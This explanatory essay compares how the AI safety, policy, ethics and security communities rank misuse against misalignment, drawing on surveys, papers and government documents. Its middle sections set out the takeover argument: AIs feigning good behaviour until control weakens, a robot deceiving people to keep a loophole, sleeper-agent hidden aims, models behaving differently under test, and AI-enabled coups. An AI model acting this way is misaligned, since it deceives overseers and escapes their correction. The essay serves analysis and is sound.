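# Misuse and Misalignment: Whether the AI Safety, Policy and Ethics Communities Agree on the Main Risk

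## What is being compared: two kinds of risk and four groups of people

Artificial intelligence (AI) could do serious harm through misuse or misalignment. Misuse occurs when a person or organisation causes harm with an AI system that does what its user wants. Deliberate misuse, such as having a chatbot write fraudulent emails, is called malicious use. Misalignment occurs when an AI system pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend. The gravest worry about misalignment is loss of control, in which humans can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop AI systems.

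People often say that these two dangers divide those who work on AI risk by profession. On this view, alignment researchers, who study how to give AI systems the aims their developers intend, fear the systems themselves, while people in government, national security and AI ethics fear what humans will do with them. Some publications support parts of this view. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) lists misaligned AI among the most discussed risks in research on existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. It describes researchers on fairness and accountability as working in parallel on the harms of present-day systems. An article on HSToday, a homeland-security news site, says that questions of control get less prominence than malicious people do, though they could prove just as dangerous.

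The picture contains three separate claims:

1. Alignment researchers put misalignment first.
2. People in policy, national security and ethics put misuse first.
3. People in policy, national security and ethics agree with one another.

Any of these claims could be true without the others, so good evidence about alignment researchers doesn't establish what the other groups think. If security officials put misuse first but ethics researchers did not, the two groups would not agree, though half of the claim about misuse would still be true. All three groups might also agree on a danger other than misuse or misalignment.

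### Where the categories come from

In a talk on current work in AI alignment, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano distinguished three dangers. An AI system may not be trying to do what we want, which is misalignment. It may do what somebody hostile or foolish wants, which is misuse. Or it may try to do what we want and fail because it is unreliable or understands people badly, which he called incompetence. These categories depend on what the system is trying to do, which was Christiano's own subject. The podcast AXRP (2021) introduced him as a learning theorist who had gone on to run the language-model alignment team at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT.

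Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) proposed a different scheme, drawn from the study of international politics, in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, an essay for the law and security site Lawfare. They thought AI risks were usually divided into misuse and accidents, and they objected to this division. By misuse they meant people using AI unethically, most clearly out of malice. Accidents were harms from systems behaving in unintended ways, such as a self-driving car misreading its surroundings. They argued that both categories focus on the final cause of a harm, the bad user or the faulty system, and leave out earlier causes. They therefore added structure, meaning the way a technology changes the incentives and competition around it.

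Their test is to imagine one person behaving differently. If a would-be attacker loses access, or an engineer takes more care, the risk of misuse or accident falls, but a structural risk stays about the same. Their example is the railways of 1914, though they grant that historians dispute it. The trains ran as intended and nobody misused them, but interlocking timetables forced states to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which may have helped to widen a war that few wanted.

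This scheme has no separate category for misalignment. A system that pursues its own aims is behaving in an unintended way, so it counts as an accident, like the car that misreads the road. Dafoe kept the same three categories in an essay on AI governance for the Future of Humanity Institute, a now-closed research centre at Oxford, and observed that many analyses of AI risk, including most of those that start from superintelligence, frame risk primarily as misuse or accidents. A policy paper on "AI accidents" may therefore cover what an alignment researcher would call misalignment.

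*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a more recent paper from Google DeepMind with Dafoe as a co-author, distinguishes misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. It defines misalignment as harm that the system knowingly causes against its developer's intent, and a mistake as harm that the system did not know it would cause. It uses "knowingly" broadly, to cover any reason for the harm that lies within the model or its training, whether or not the model could put it into words. Its examples of misalignment therefore include a standard concern of AI ethics, a system that disproportionately rejects loan applications from minority groups. Its definition of misuse is narrow, because the user has to be acting against the developer's intent. Read literally, it leaves out a government that builds its own surveillance system and uses it against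 dissidents.

An accident is unintended harm from a system that fails or is misconfigured, whether or not the system has aims of its own. Structural risk is harm from the way AI changes incentives, competition or the distribution of power, with no single misuser or faulty system to blame.

### One outbreak, four causes

An AI system could help cause a disease outbreak in several ways. A terrorist could ask it how to make the pathogen. The system could arrange the release itself to pursue a goal nobody gave it. A vaccine laboratory could ask it to plan an experiment, and the plan could be sound on paper but fail because the system had no information that a seal was broken. Or competing firms that sell AI tools for biology could drop their safety checks one after another for fear of losing customers, until a buyer's work with one of the tools led to an outbreak. The schemes classify these causes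 differently, even though the harm is the same.

| Cause of the outbreak | Christiano | Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Shah and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| A terrorist asks for help | Misuse | Misuse | Misuse |
| The system pursues its own aim | Misalignment | Accident | Misalignment |
| A laboratory makes an error | Incompetence | Accident | Mistake |
| Competing firms drop their checks | No separate category | Structure | Structural risk |

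Sorting the risks matters because their remedies differ. A developer can guard against the terrorist by restricting access, watching for suspicious requests and protecting the model from theft. A system with its own aims requires better training and oversight, plus safeguards that treat it as an untrustworthy insider. Ordinary testing and engineering would catch many laboratory errors. Zwetsloot and Dafoe would look to rules that bind all the competing firms, since one scrupulous firm would lose business and change little.

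Grouping risks by subject hides these differences. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) classifies the risk from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons as intentional and caused by humans. That description fits the terrorist but not the other three causes, so a survey question about "biological risk" can mean different things to different respondents.

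Real cases also mix the categories. Even after the firms dropped their checks, nobody would fall ill without a careless or malicious customer. Zwetsloot and Dafoe found such a mixture in the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. Investigators found that the car had detected the victim in time to brake, although early commentary had blamed its vision system. Engineers had switched off the emergency braking because they feared that an over-sensitive system would make the car look bad beside its competitors. Shah and colleagues concede that their own four areas overlap, as when a misaligned system recruits a malicious person to help it copy itself out of the company. Richard Ngo, in the talk *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, proposes dropping the distinction between misuse and misalignment altogether.

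There is at least one practical reason to distinguish misuse from misalignment. A system that reliably does what its user wants is aligned with that user, who may be a terrorist. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, consider both risks severe. They argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly make catastrophic misuse more likely, but think that better techniques could in principle avoid this trade-off.

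### The four communities

The names of the communities are approximate. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) uses "AI-Ethics community" and "AI-Safety community" explicitly "for the sake of convenience", and neither community has formal membership.

The AI safety community consists of researchers and organisations concerned with severe harm from advanced AI. Alignment researchers are the members who work on misalignment. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace the community's ideas to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about superintelligent machines as a threat to human survival, and then to a 2016 paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which turned such worries into technical problems for machine-learning researchers. Members tend to have trained in computer science, mathematics or philosophy, and they work at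 AI companies, non-profit institutes and university centres. Effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good, has shaped the field's priorities. According to *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), an ethnography by Ahmed and colleagues found that the community is close-knit, exchanges ideas through forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions, and relies heavily on trust and reputation. The field has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, had to assemble a collection of safety papers to study, partly from the output of 35 laboratories and individual researchers.

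The AI ethics community consists of researchers and advocates concerned with fairness, accountability, rights and power in AI systems. Roytburg and Miller trace its roots to critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of science and technology. Its two main conferences, the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT) and the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES), both date from 2018. Many of its members work in universities, and others work in independent bodies such as the Distributed AI Research Institute. They typically study sociotechnical harms such as discrimination and surveillance, which a technology produces together with the institutions that build and deploy it. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh mention that the safety and ethics communities draw on different sources of funding. Experts interviewed for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026)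 thought that even the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which is meant for both communities, leaned towards safety, because "the safety groups have money and presence".

The AI policy community includes officials, legislators, think-tank staff and governance researchers who work on rules for AI. They usually trained in law, economics or political science. Governments pay the officials, while think tanks rely largely on grants and contracts. Their work appears more often as briefs, consultations and draft laws than as conference papers. In an essay for the Future of Humanity Institute, Dafoe wrote that most economists and policy analysts come closest to seeing AI as a general-purpose technology, like steam power or electricity. The dangers he lists under this view include greater inequality, easier repression and less stable nuclear deterrence. Several of these are structural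 risks, which is an early reason to doubt that policy people simply put misuse first.

The national security community consists of defence, intelligence and security officials and the analysts who advise them. Public money pays for most of their work, and much of it is never published. The rest appears in think-tank papers and on sites such as Lawfare. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, people who worked on misuse looked for lessons from other fields whose knowledge has both peaceful and hostile uses, especially biotechnology, while people who worked on accidents turned to machine-learning engineers. Security analysts do both. *AI Accidents* (Arnold and Toner, 2021), written for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, examines failures of fragile machine-learning systems in power plants, financial markets and weapons.

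### Who overlaps with whom

Safety and ethics researchers seem to work mostly apart. Roytburg and Miller examined 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and reported that 83.1 per cent of collaborations stayed within one field. This figure calls for some caution because they sorted the papers by keyword, and 51 per cent of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers had used terms from both the safety and ethics lists. They also left out preprints, where much safety research first appears. But Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, who used a different collection of papers and classified them with a language model, found something similar, with 75 per cent of ethics papers and 60 per cent of safety papers never referring to the other field. The two groups differ more in whom they work with and cite than in what they study, since Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also found both fields paying growing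 attention to malicious use.

The safety and policy communities overlap, at least among governance researchers. Dafoe directed the Centre for the Governance of AI at the Future of Humanity Institute, where Christiano was a research associate. Zwetsloot and Dafoe thanked that institute and OpenAI for institutional support in the essay that gave policy analysts their third category of risk. Both organisations also supported alignment research. Dafoe was later named on Google DeepMind's plan for technical safety. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, published *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023), on how governments and others could best promote alignment work.

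Surveys have treated the two groups as one population. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, ac and jonasschuett, 2021) used a single list of 135 safety and governance researchers, of whom 75 replied. The list included people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, at CSET, and at Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that Christiano advised. Governance researchers on such a list cannot represent legislators or civil servants, most of whom have never worked at or with these institutions.

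### What it means to put a risk first

Political scientists use the term "epistemic community" for a network of experts with recognised competence in some field. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) explains that the members share principles, beliefs about causes, standards of evidence and a policy project. When comparing communities, it helps to separate their beliefs about how likely each risk is, their priorities for their own work, the language they use in public and the remedies they propose, because these need not match.

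Google DeepMind's plan shows that a developer's priorities can differ from its beliefs about risk. Shah and colleagues leave mistakes out of the plan because they think severe harm from them is much less likely than harm from misuse or misalignment. They leave out structural risks because these often call for new norms and institutions, which an AI developer is badly placed to supply. The omission of structural risks therefore doesn't show that the company thinks they are less likely to cause severe harm.

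Public language can mislead in a similar way. Guest and colleagues recommend that public-interest institutions support the kinds of alignment work that reduce "accident or misuse risks". Their abstract is about alignment, but a reader who searched it for the word "misalignment" would miss this.

People who disagree completely about the main danger may still support the same rule. Close monitoring of an AI system, for example, helps to catch both a terrorist who is using it and a system with its own aims. Different kinds of evidence also show different things. A survey that asks for probabilities measures beliefs, a count of papers is better evidence of priorities, a summit declaration shows public language, and a bill sets out remedies.

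## Why alignment researchers put misaligned systems first, and how far they agree

The case for putting misalignment first is mainly about AI systems more capable than today's. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, who argue that misalignment could be catastrophic but think misuse could be too, write about artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean future AI agents with general intelligence. According to *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, many of the scenarios assume AI of at least human level. The argument goes back to Bostrom and Yudkowsky, and Christiano later recast it for modern machine learning. Four of its steps explain how a misaligned system could cause a catastrophe, and a fifth explains why such a system would be more dangerous than a human with the same technology.

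### From training to takeover

Developers shape an AI system's aims indirectly. They score its behaviour, and an algorithm adjusts the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. The score can be a poor measure of what the developers want. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, a blog post for general readers, gives the example of a robot police officer built to reduce the crime rate. The robot lowers the recorded rate by making crimes hard to report, then deceives people to stop them closing the loophole. A better score would not remove the problem entirely, because different aims can produce the same behaviour in training. A system that aims to help people and one that aims to win their approval may act identically until the helpful answer is unwelcome.

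The same intermediate goals are also useful for many different aims. Whether a system aims to prove theorems or to make money, it will do better with more computers and fail if somebody switches it off. Alignment researchers call this pattern instrumental convergence. It requires a system that pursues long-term goals, but not malice or a survival instinct. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety experts, two of whom stressed that only systems with enough of this kind of agency are worrying.

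A capable system with the wrong aims would have a reason to behave well for as long as humans could correct it. In Christiano's version, as Astral Codex Ten retells it, AIs with all sorts of goals do what their trainers want because this keeps them running and puts them in charge of important resources. Developers could then learn little about a system's aims from its good behaviour. The systems could keep behaving well while conditions were stable, but anything that weakened human control might lead many of them at once to pursue their real goals. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) cites demonstrations of "sleeper agents", models that hide an aim until they can act on it. Researchers planted those aims on purpose, so the demonstrations show that hidden aims are possible but not how often ordinary training would produce them.

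A mistake of this kind might be impossible to undo. Aircraft designers could learn from early crashes, but if a misaligned system had already seized the means of stopping it, nobody could apply the lesson. One of McLean's interviewees thought the danger might pass if the first five or so AGI systems were well enough aligned, since they could stop a misaligned sixth from taking power. Another, Daniel Filan, was sceptical. Even the optimistic view requires developers to align several systems in a row while the technology is still new to them.

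A human who misuses AI has limits that a misaligned system would lack. Terrorists and dictators need helpers, who may refuse or inform on them. Terrorists and dictators also tire and die, and dictators want living subjects to rule. An AI system could run many copies of itself, and nothing guarantees that its aims would allow people to survive. Adam Gleave, another of McLean's interviewees, suggested imagining a thousand copies of oneself working constantly. He compared them with the team behind Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, and thought that team probably had no more than 100 members.

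The comparison with human misusers is the weakest part of the argument. Davidson and colleagues accept that even dictators have always relied on soldiers, officials and workers, but they think advanced AI could replace them all with systems loyal to one person. The human limits would still constrain a terrorist with a chatbot, but they would constrain a head of state with an automated army much less.

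Researchers who take the argument seriously can still differ greatly about the danger, because their estimates depend on the probability they give to each step. Someone who thinks each of the first four steps is 80 per cent likely, given the ones before it, arrives at about a 41 per cent chance of catastrophe. At 50 per cent for each step, the result is about 6 per cent.

### How researchers divided the risk

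The August 2020 survey by Clarke, Carlier and Schuett shows how researchers in the field weighed this argument against others. The 75 safety and governance researchers who replied had to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and estimate how likely it was that each of five scenarios, or something else, was responsible.

| Scenario | What happens | Kind of risk |
|---|---|---|
| "Superintelligence" | One AI system with hostile goals quickly becomes able to dominate the world | Misalignment |
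| Influence-seeking AIs | Training accidentally produces many AIs that seek influence, and humans lose all control of the future | Misalignment |
| Easy-to-measure goals | AIs pursue what is easy to measure instead of what people care about, and humans lose some control of the future | Misalignment, partly structural |
| War | Developments in AI bring about or worsen a catastrophic war between humans | Misuse or structural risk |
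| Misuse | One or more actors intentionally misuse AI, outside a war of that kind | Misuse |

Clarke and colleagues did not attach the labels in the last column, and other readers might sort the scenarios differently.

No scenario stood out, as the median probability for each of the five was between 10 and 12.5 per cent, with 20 per cent for "other scenarios". Respondents gave these probabilities on the assumption that a catastrophe had happened, so they are not estimates of the overall chance of catastrophic misuse. Clarke and colleagues also asked how likely any existential catastrophe from AI was, and the median answer was 10 per cent. A respondent who gave 10 per cent both for that question and for the misuse scenario would put the chance of a misuse catastrophe at 1 per cent.

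How the survey divides the scenarios also affects the ranking. Misalignment has three scenarios, and the median respondent gave them a combined 50 per cent. The misuse scenario excludes any catastrophe in a war that would not have happened without AI, even if people deliberately used AI-enabled weapons in that war. The mean probability for each of the five scenarios was between 15 and 18 per cent, so war and misuse together received roughly a third. Misalignment came first on this grouping, but the respondents as a whole also took harm by humans seriously.

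Individual respondents often held strong opinions that do not show in the medians. For every scenario, at least one person gave a probability of 70 per cent or more, while 64 per cent of respondents gave 10 per cent or less to each of at least three scenarios. The middle half of the answers on "Superintelligence" ran from 5 to 20 per cent. Respondents' confidence in their estimates was low, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. Sixty-nine per cent said they had lowered their estimate for "Superintelligence" since their first year in the field. Clarke and colleagues suggest that some of them may simply have come to expect another disaster to happen first.

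Technical and governance researchers differed slightly, in the direction that the popular picture predicts. According to Astral Codex Ten, whose author had seen the unpublished full paper, people in government and policy tended to worry more about war and misuse, and technical people more about AIs that optimise for the wrong thing. The author estimated the gap at something like 10 per cent against 15 per cent, from graphs that were hard to read. Both groups were specialists within one community who had chosen to work on severe risks from AI.

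Such estimates depend heavily on who answers and how. In May 2021, Rob Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, and 44 replied. He asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. The median answer was 30 per cent, three times the median that Clarke and colleagues had found for AI catastrophes of every kind, including misuse.

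Part of the gap comes from MIRI staff, whose median answer was 70 per cent. They made up 5 of the 27 respondents who told Bensinger where they worked, but only 1 of 43 in the earlier survey. Without them and everyone who named no employer, the median is still 26 per cent. The format may also have contributed. Clarke and colleagues offered a list with fourteen options below 10 per cent and two above 90, which may have made low answers seem normal, while Bensinger had respondents enter their own figure. He asked no parallel question about misuse, so his survey shows serious concern about misalignment but not that respondents put it first.

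### Dissent over the takeover scenario

McLean's interviews, held between March 2023 and February 2024, add experts' reasons to the survey figures. He asked each expert for the most likely way in which AI could bring about an existential catastrophe. Takeover by a misaligned system was the most common answer. Seven of the 17 accepted that scenario to some degree and two explicitly rejected it. The other eight cannot be counted as accepting or rejecting it, because McLean did not cover every theme in every interview. His sample lacks firm sceptics, since all his interviewees were at least somewhat persuaded that AI was an existential risk. It also lacks some of the people most convinced of the danger, because nobody from MIRI was available.

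Alex Turner rejected the first step of the argument. He observed that a user can ask a language model for a short script in a few words, without listing conditions, and usually get what they had in mind. In older stories of AI disaster, the AI was more like a literal-minded genie that carried out requests in ways nobody wanted. Turner still thought an AI takeover was possible, but he expected the cause to be a human asking for it. His example was North Korea telling a sophisticated AI to kill everyone in the United States and hide who was responsible.

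His observation is good evidence against the genie. It is weaker evidence against a system that understands its users perfectly but has other aims, because according to the argument such a system would also be helpful. So the disagreement is about how often training produces hidden aims, which ordinary use of a chatbot cannot settle.

Nora Belrose put the chance of an AI takeover at around 1 per cent, and thought a military AI would be the most likely to carry one out because it would have weapons from the start. She was more worried that AI would permanently concentrate wealth and power, which she put at around 5 per cent. Most people can now earn something by working, which limits how poor they can become, but that protection could disappear if AI did every job better. She therefore favoured open-source AI, which anyone can download and run. She accepted that this would help some terrorists,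 but did not think the risk outweighed the benefit. By contrast, another interviewee named the misuse of open-source models as the greater existential threat.

Gillian Hadfield feared that people might lose trust in banks, courts and other institutions, and stop relying on them, if these institutions came to depend on AI systems that cannot reliably follow social and legal rules. The economy could then collapse and find it hard to recover. Four interviewees were largely uncertain and expected a chain of events too complicated for any single story.

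Some of these dissenters had concerns closer to structural risk than to misuse. AI Impacts, a research group that runs surveys on the future of AI, includes a similar concern in its list of routes to existential catastrophe, in which AI intensifies competition until the result is bad for everyone involved. A researcher who doubts the AI takeover scenario may therefore be no more likely to support a policy focused on terrorists than one focused on rogue AI.

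### Power in human hands

By 2024 some members of the community thought it had focused too much on misalignment. In *Updates on the EA catastrophic risk landscape*, Todd (2024) summarised more than 25 conversations, mostly with senior managers and researchers working on catastrophic risks. He found it plausible that misalignment received somewhat too much attention compared with misuse and concentration of power, and he saw very little work on problems that would remain even if AI were aligned. He could not name his sources, so it is hard to tell how widely they shared this view. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview of Transformative AI Misuse Risks* (2024) argues that the literature also focuses too much on misalignment.

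These critics have larger disasters in mind than a chatbot that helps someone build a bomb. *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* (Martin, 2024) describes three main types. AI could help a bad value system gain absolute control over most of humanity, cause or worsen a catastrophic war, or make civilisation fragile enough to decay, even without any AI taking over.

Some of the dispute is about labels. The Center on Long-Term Risk counts reckless deployment without adequate safeguards as misuse. Four of McLean's interviewees also stressed recklessness or a lack of care by AI companies, but as part of their explanation of how humanity might die out. A company that rushes a misaligned system to market could be discussed as a case of either misuse or misalignment. Ngo told McLean that he expected the line between the two to blur, and he later proposed in *Reframing AGI Threat Models*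 that the field drop the distinction.

Davidson and colleagues give the most detailed account of a danger that remains even if alignment succeeds. They argue that a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize control of a country, including an established democracy. The most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies. They could staff an army or a government with AI systems that obey only them. They could also build secret loyalties into systems that others use, or keep the most capable systems for themselves and use them to plan the coup and develop weapons. The steps are almost the same as in a takeover by misaligned AI, except that the AI seizes power on somebody's behalf. Davidson has said the two risks are comparably important.

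A reader of Todd's article objected that they could not see how an AI could be both superintelligent and under human control, as misuse would require. If alignment is hard, nobody will be able to misuse such a system and preventing misuse will not avert the disaster, whereas human users become the main danger if alignment is easy. AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* reports that alignment researchers generally did not think current research was on track to solve alignment, which gives them a reason to worry about the system before its user. Another reader suggested a counterexample to the objection, an extremely advanced language model that might give detailed advice on how to become a world leader while only ever predicting text.

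A second objection, raised in the discussion of the coup report, is that work to prevent human coups could do harm, because rule by misaligned AI might be much worse than rule by a few humans. Suppose that a human coup would destroy a tenth of the value of the future, that an AI takeover would destroy nearly all of it, and that a coup would end the race that makes an AI takeover likely. A coup would then reduce the expected loss if the chance of an AI takeover were above about 10 per cent.

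The calculation assumes that coups are equally likely whether or not alignment is going well. One participant in the same discussion pointed out that plotters could succeed only if their AI systems handed them power afterwards, so successful coups would mostly happen where an AI takeover was unlikely anyway. Davidson also disputes the calculation's values, because he thinks one person ruling the world might be even worse than an AI takeover.

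Davidson points out that checking models for hidden loyalties, monitoring what they do and protecting them from tampering would help against both kinds of takeover. To reduce the risk that people misuse aligned AGI, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung recommend robust systems, methods for controlling AI and especially good governance.

### Likelihood and neglect

Alignment researchers can answer the charge of one-sidedness by arguing that an extra researcher may achieve more by working on misalignment, even if misuse is more likely to cause a disaster. Police forces, armies and intelligence agencies already exist to stop terrorists and hostile states, and they will take on AI-assisted attacks as part of that work. Few institutions outside the AI safety community have had any reason to study AI systems with aims of their own. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential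 threat of AI?* found little sign that existential risk was the main worry even among AI researchers at large.

This argument is about priorities, so its conclusion depends on what other people are working on. Davidson argues the same way for the opposite side when he says that AI-enabled coups are much more neglected than AI takeover. Both claims can be true, because he is looking at how effort is divided within the safety community, while the defenders of alignment work are looking at the world outside it.

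Evidence from 2026 suggests that leading figures in the community had come to agree with much of Davidson's case. In February, 59 people invited to the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field, answered questions about risks and resources and allowed the organisers to publish their replies. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25 per cent. Yet 43 of the 59 wanted more effort to go into preventing humans from using AI to take over. On a scale from −2 ("much less") to +2 ("much more"), that work averaged +0.78, while work on takeover by misaligned AI averaged −0.14.

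The group may still have feared misaligned AI even though the second figure is close to zero, because the organisers asked how the community should change its spending from current levels. A respondent who thought misalignment the greatest danger could have answered "less" if he believed work on it already had enough money. The question may also have confused people. A commenter on the published results guessed that some attendees imagined a fixed budget, in which more for one cause meant less for another, while others voted for more of everything. He also complained that the organisers had invited people with similar views and given them reading that promoted work on human takeover. The organisers accepted that the guest list was selective, but thought many guests had answered the question before doing the reading.

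The argument from neglect can apply to some kinds of misuse and not others, as one respondent's comment shows. The respondent wrote that national security agencies would probably deal with AI-enabled bioterrorism, so the community should spend less on it. But the respondent added that the same agencies might be the source of an authoritarian takeover, so nobody could rely on them to prevent one.

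Answers on misaligned AI also varied with how soon people expected AGI. Those who gave AGI an even chance of arriving by 2032 leaned towards spending more on preventing takeover by misaligned AI, while those who expected it later leaned clearly towards spending less.

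## Why national security analysts and officials emphasise misuse

Security agencies start with people who mean harm and ask what AI lets them do, so they do not have to speculate about whether adversaries exist or what they want. Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, took this approach in his annual threat speech in October 2025. He said that terrorists were using AI for propaganda and to scout targets, and that hostile states were using it to manipulate elections and sharpen their cyberattacks (Insurance Journal, 2025). He also said that the number of people under investigation for activity on behalf of foreign states had risen by 35 per cent (The Algemeiner, 2025).

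In 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,000. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) cite the attack as an example of what a determined group can do with limited expertise. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Wang was running the data company Scale AI at the time. They argue that AI could guide a similar group through designing a pathogen, finding the materials and releasing it. Unlike sarin, a pathogen could spread from person to person.

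The Tokyo attack is better evidence of motive than of what AI would add, since the cult made its weapon without AI. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore also argue that defenders are at a disadvantage. Vaccines and cures take longer to develop than a new pathogen takes to spread. Power and water companies often run old software that they cannot easily update, and an attacker needs only one flaw. Someone who hacked enough digital thermostats, for example, could switch them on and off every few minutes until the power surges burned out transformers that take years to replace.

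Governments already know how to act against human attackers. They track fissile material, restrict the ingredients of chemical weapons and prosecute smugglers. Hendrycks and colleagues want to extend these methods to AI. They propose tracking advanced chips, guarding the files that contain a trained model and having AI companies block dangerous requests, much as DNA synthesis companies screen orders for known pathogens.

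People outside the security agencies share the fear of biological attack. Axios reports in *Behind the Curtain* that almost all the AI leaders it asks in private name a killer pathogen as their greatest worry. This evidence is anecdotal, but it counts against the view that technical people worry about misalignment while only officials worry about misuse.

### The 2018 report on malicious use

AI safety researchers helped to write an early and detailed statement of the security case, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018). The report built on a workshop in Oxford for experts on AI safety, drones, cybersecurity, autonomous weapons and counterterrorism. Its 26 authors included Dafoe and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, who was the first author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Others came from the cybersecurity company Endgame and the Center for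 a New American Security, a defence think tank. The Future of Life Institute, which funds work on existential risk, provided a grant.

Brundage and colleagues defined malicious use loosely, as any practice intended to compromise the security of individuals, groups or a society. They expected AI to make existing attacks cheaper and new ones possible. An online fraudster, for instance, had to choose between sending a crude message to thousands of people and researching one victim closely enough to write a convincing message. AI could do the research and writing for every victim.

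*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) focuses on misuse partly because the subject seemed neglected. Safety researchers were studying unintended harm, and work on the social effects of AI had paid more attention to problems such as algorithmic bias. The report covers only technology that existed or was plausible within five years, which excludes most of the systems that alignment researchers worry about. It also leaves out the danger that competing groups would neglect safety, or that fast autonomous weapons would cause a conflict to spiral out of control, though it calls such threats "real, important, and urgent".

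The choice of subject is therefore poor evidence that the authors feared misuse more than misalignment. Their conclusion does discuss powerful future AI systems, which people could give dangerous goals by hacking them or building their own. But they acknowledged many disagreements among themselves and did not rank this danger against that of a system acquiring such goals by accident.

### Measuring what a model adds

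People who write rules have a practical reason to focus on misuse, because testers can ask how much a model would help a particular attacker. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) sets out a procedure for answering this question. The institute belonged to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal standards agency, and published this second draft of its voluntary guidance in January 2025. Foundation models are general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, and "dual-use" means they can be used for both peaceful and harmful purposes.

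Before training a model, the developer lists possible attackers, the tasks each would have to complete and which of those tasks the model might help with. The developer then estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, given the tools the attacker already has. The risk that the model adds is called its marginal risk, and it is small if the model only repeats what is in a library book. Testers later measure how well the model performs the relevant tasks, and a "red team" acts as the attacker and tries to get round the safeguards.

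Suppose an attack has four steps and a group has a 50 per cent chance of completing each in turn, so its overall chance of success is about 6 per cent. A model that raises the chance at one step to 90 per cent raises the overall chance to about 11 per cent. If another step requires a laboratory that the group cannot get, the overall chance is zero however good the model's advice is. The guidance similarly warns that controls on physical materials may matter more than anything the model can do.

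Such tests are still difficult to run. The U.S. AI Safety Institute concedes that developers may be unable to match a real attacker's time and expertise, and that a realistic test could itself be dangerous or unethical. A model may do well on a simple test and then fail under more realistic conditions.

Testing for misalignment is also difficult because the system may be hiding its aims. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, points out that models may behave differently in tests than in use. If they do, tests for misuse could also mislead, because a model that deliberately performed badly would seem less useful to an attacker than it was.

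The guidance does not cover accidental harm to public safety, which makes it narrower than the 2023 executive order from which the institute took its definition of a dual-use model. The order gave three examples of dangerous abilities: helping non-experts to make or use CBRN weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. The first two fit easily into a guide to deliberate misuse, but the third fits only if a person exploits the ability.

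### Two institutes change their names

On 14 February 2025 the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* explained that the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications. Its examples were all forms of misuse: chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would gain a criminal misuse team and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

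In the same announcement, Kyle said that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had focused on security from the start. Ten days later Kyle (2025) wrote to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the House of Commons science and technology committee, that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious people, and that the government must not ignore them. The letter shows that Britain's concern still extended beyond human attackers, although the press release alone would suggest otherwise.

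The American government gave different reasons when it renamed its own institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation on 3 June 2025. Lutnick complained in the *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2025) that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. The centre would concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It would also assess international competition in AI, resist burdensome foreign regulation of American technology and help ensure American dominance of international standards.

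The statement does not mention loss of control, and the word "demonstrable" favours dangers with a track record. However, the department does ask the centre to look for backdoors and other covert behaviour in adversaries' AI systems. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour triggered by a particular signal, as in the sleeper agents. The department was worried about foreign governments planting backdoors, not about backdoors arising by accident in training.

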